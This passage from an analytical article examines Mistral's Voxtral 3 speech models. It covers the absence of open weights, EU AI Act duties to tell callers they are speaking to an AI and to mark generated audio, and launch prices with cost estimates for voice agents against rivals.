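Le Recul's main objection is that Mistral made its name with open models and has now released a whole generation without one. GYIBB's *Mistral Voxtral 3 Review (2026)* includes the same complaint, but it summarises only 21 user comments, a sample GYIBB labels low confidence. The review also wrongly says there is no self-hosting, which Mistral offers by contract. But users who would never sign such a contract, such as a student, a volunteer project or a two-person company, could run Realtime in February without asking anyone and can't do that with Realtime 3.

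By Mistral's own arguments for open weights, customers of Voxtral 3 have less sovereignty than customers of Mistral Large 4. In August, Mistral wrote that open weights let customers see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. When it released the weights of Large 4 in the autumn, it added that organisations could use and improve that model without depending on Mistral to serve it through an API. Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the post.

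Mistral makes its best defence in the same post: "Sovereignty does not always require self-hosting". A hospital may care only that patients' voice data stays in Europe and that a European company is responsible for it, and it may have nobody who could run a downloaded model. The EU endpoint with zero retention would be enough for this hospital, once Mistral offers both for the models the hospital uses. A ministry that worries about losing access in a political dispute or a bankruptcy would need the weights on its own disks.

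Mistral may also have commercial reasons. If anyone can download a model, other hosting companies can sell access to it for less because they didn't pay to train it. But the licence for Large 4 already deals with this by letting companies use and modify the model commercially while requiring a separate licence from Mistral to sell access to it as a service. Similar terms would have worked for the transcription models. The speech model is a harder case because people could use cloned voices to impersonate others.

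Mistral could still release weights for Voxtral 3. Large 4 also began as a public preview, and its weights followed about three weeks later. But Mistral's changelog entry for Large 4 included a promise from the first day that open weights were coming soon, and the entry for Voxtral 3 does not. By early November, Releasebot had listed the Large 4 weights but none for Voxtral 3. The only open-source release mentioned in the summary of Mistral's 1 December article is the multilingual text normaliser.

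### Telling callers that they are speaking to an AI

Wherever the models run, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks to people to make sure they know it is an AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Mistral provides the speech models, but a clinic that builds a voice agent with them and puts it into service under its own name probably counts as the agent's provider.

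One sentence at the start of the call is enough notice, such as "You're speaking to an automated assistant." Fernandez includes this notice in the first step of his plan for a phone agent, before transcription begins. Mistral's scripted call with Béatrice has no such sentence, though the script may start after the greeting. A more natural voice makes it harder for a clinic to argue that callers could obviously tell they were speaking to a machine.

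The Act also requires the provider of a system that generates audio to mark the output in a way that software can detect. For TTS 3, this duty falls most naturally on Mistral. If a newspaper publishes an article as an MP3, the file's data could include a label. A phone call carries only sound, so the mark would have to be a watermark, a pattern in the sound that listeners don't notice. Phone lines that cut off everything above 3,400 hertz would erase any watermark above that limit. The Act requires robust marking only as far as technically feasible, so a clinic should ask Mistral whether TTS 3 adds a watermark and whether it survives a phone call.

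If generated speech resembles a real person and could pass for a genuine recording, whoever uses it has to disclose that it is artificial. A clinic that clones its receptionist's voice therefore has to tell callers that the voice is artificial, as well as get her consent.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment gave some providers longer to start marking generated content, but only for systems on the market before 2 August. Voxtral 3 came out in October, so it presumably gets no extra time.

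### The price list

The table shows the launch prices, as KIberblick and Le Recul give them, next to what the previous models cost on Mistral's price page in August:

| Service | Voxtral 3 | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.0035 per minute | $0.003 |
| Small Transcribe 3 | $0.004 per minute | – |
| Realtime 3 | $0.008 per minute | $0.006 |
| TTS 3 | $13 per million characters | $16 |
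| Voice agent with Mistral Small 4 | $0.04 per minute | – |
| Voice agent with a larger language model | $0.08 per minute | – |

The price of live transcription rose by a third and that of transcribing recordings by about a sixth, while the price of generated speech fell by almost a fifth. The first Voxtral models cost even less, starting at $0.001 a minute in July 2025, according to The Decoder.

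These are small amounts for most uses. An hour-long meeting costs 21 cents with Mini and 24 cents with Small, so a team with ten such meetings a week pays about $10 a month for either. Mini saves only three cents an hour, and Small has only a tiny advantage in English. TTS 3 costs about 8 cents to read out a newspaper article of 6,000 characters and $6.50 for a book of 500,000 characters.

Mistral announced a price of $0.0035 a minute for Mini Transcribe 3 in October, but its December article on how the models work gives $0.003. Mini Transcribe 2 cost $0.003, so Mistral probably repeated the old price by mistake. It could also have cut the price since the launch, but that article would be an odd place to announce it. Transcribing 1,000 hours of recordings would cost $180 at the lower price and $210 at the higher one, and it is safer to budget for the higher one.

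### What a ten-minute call costs

The basic voice agent costs $0.04 a minute, or 40 cents for a ten-minute call, which covers listening, reasoning and speaking. Mistral also sells each of these separately, so their separate prices give a rough split of the 40 cents.

The estimate assumes that Realtime 3 processes audio for the whole call, including while the agent is talking. The agent speaks for half the call at 150 words a minute, which comes to 4,500 characters at six characters per word, including the space. The language model runs 30 times, with 3,000 input tokens each time and 1,100 output tokens in total. In August, Mistral Small 4 cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

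| Part of the call | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 10 minutes × $0.008 | $0.080 |
| Speaking | 4,500 characters × $13 per million | $0.059 |
| Reasoning | 90,000 tokens in, 1,100 out | $0.014 |
| Everything else | Remainder of the $0.40 | $0.247 |

Listening accounts for a fifth of the managed agent's price and speaking for about 15%. Speech would cost 9 cents if the agent spoke 80% of the time and 2 cents if it spoke 20% of the time. In both cases, the separate models cost less than half as much as the managed agent. The rest of the price covers running the session, connecting the models and Mistral's margin.

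A developer could save most of that by connecting the models with LiveKit's own software. Fernandez gives an example of 1,000 four-minute calls, in which the agent speaks about 1,500 characters per call. Live transcription costs $32 and speech generation costs $19.50, for a total of $51.50 before the language model. The managed agent would cost $160 for the same calls. The saving of roughly $100 wouldn't pay for a day of a developer's time, and the developer's system would need its own hosting. With 100,000 calls, the saving would be about $10,000, and building the agent from separate parts starts to make sense.

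The larger language model doubles the price to 80 cents. Mistral doesn't name the model, and Le Recul found nothing to suggest that it is Mistral Large 4. If it were, the same 30 requests would cost less than 7 cents at Large 4's list price, excluding the charge for reasoning, whereas Mistral charges an extra 40 cents. For a clinic that wants better reasoning and has a capable developer, this difference is the stronger argument for assembling its own agent.

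### Rivals and extra costs

ElevenLabs charges $0.08 a minute for its voice agent pipeline, according to Le Recul, so ten minutes cost 80 cents, twice as much as Mistral's basic agent and the same as the one with a larger language model. Its speech-to-speech models cost $0.08 a minute plus the use of the language model. ElevenLabs promises faster conversation with these models, and KIberblick reports the company's figure of 0.57 seconds for a reply from v1 Max. These are list prices, and a cheaper agent can cost more overall if it fails more often. If a receptionist whose time costs $24 an hour needs five minutes to sort out a failed call, each failure costs $2. An agent that costs 40 cents more per call would pay for itself if it prevented one failure in every five calls.

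For recordings, the cheapest alternative is OpenAI's Whisper, which is free to download, but KIberblick points out that a company needs its own hardware and someone to maintain it. At $50 an hour, one hour of that person's work costs as much as transcribing about 240 hours of audio with Mini Transcribe 3. Whisper is therefore worth considering for very large archives or recordings that must stay on site, but its error rate is far higher in many languages.

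Mistral's price for the agent doesn't include phone service. Le Recul notes that a company connects the agent to the phone service it already has, so it pays for the number and calls separately. At an assumed one cent a minute, the line would add 10 cents to a ten-minute call. Hosted tools may also cost extra. On Mistral's August price page, a web search cost 3 cents and a document library lookup cost 1 cent, though Mistral may charge differently for tools in a voice agent. A hospital that needs guaranteed service levels could also pay more, since the same page offered an enterprise version of some APIs at 75% above the list price.

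Fernandez expects the work around the models to be the largest cost of a first project. Somebody has to plan the conversations, connect the agent to the booking system, test it on noisy calls, and make sure a person can take over. If that takes a developer 20 days at $500 a day, the clinic spends $10,000 before the first patient calls, which is the price of 25,000 ten-minute calls with the basic agent.
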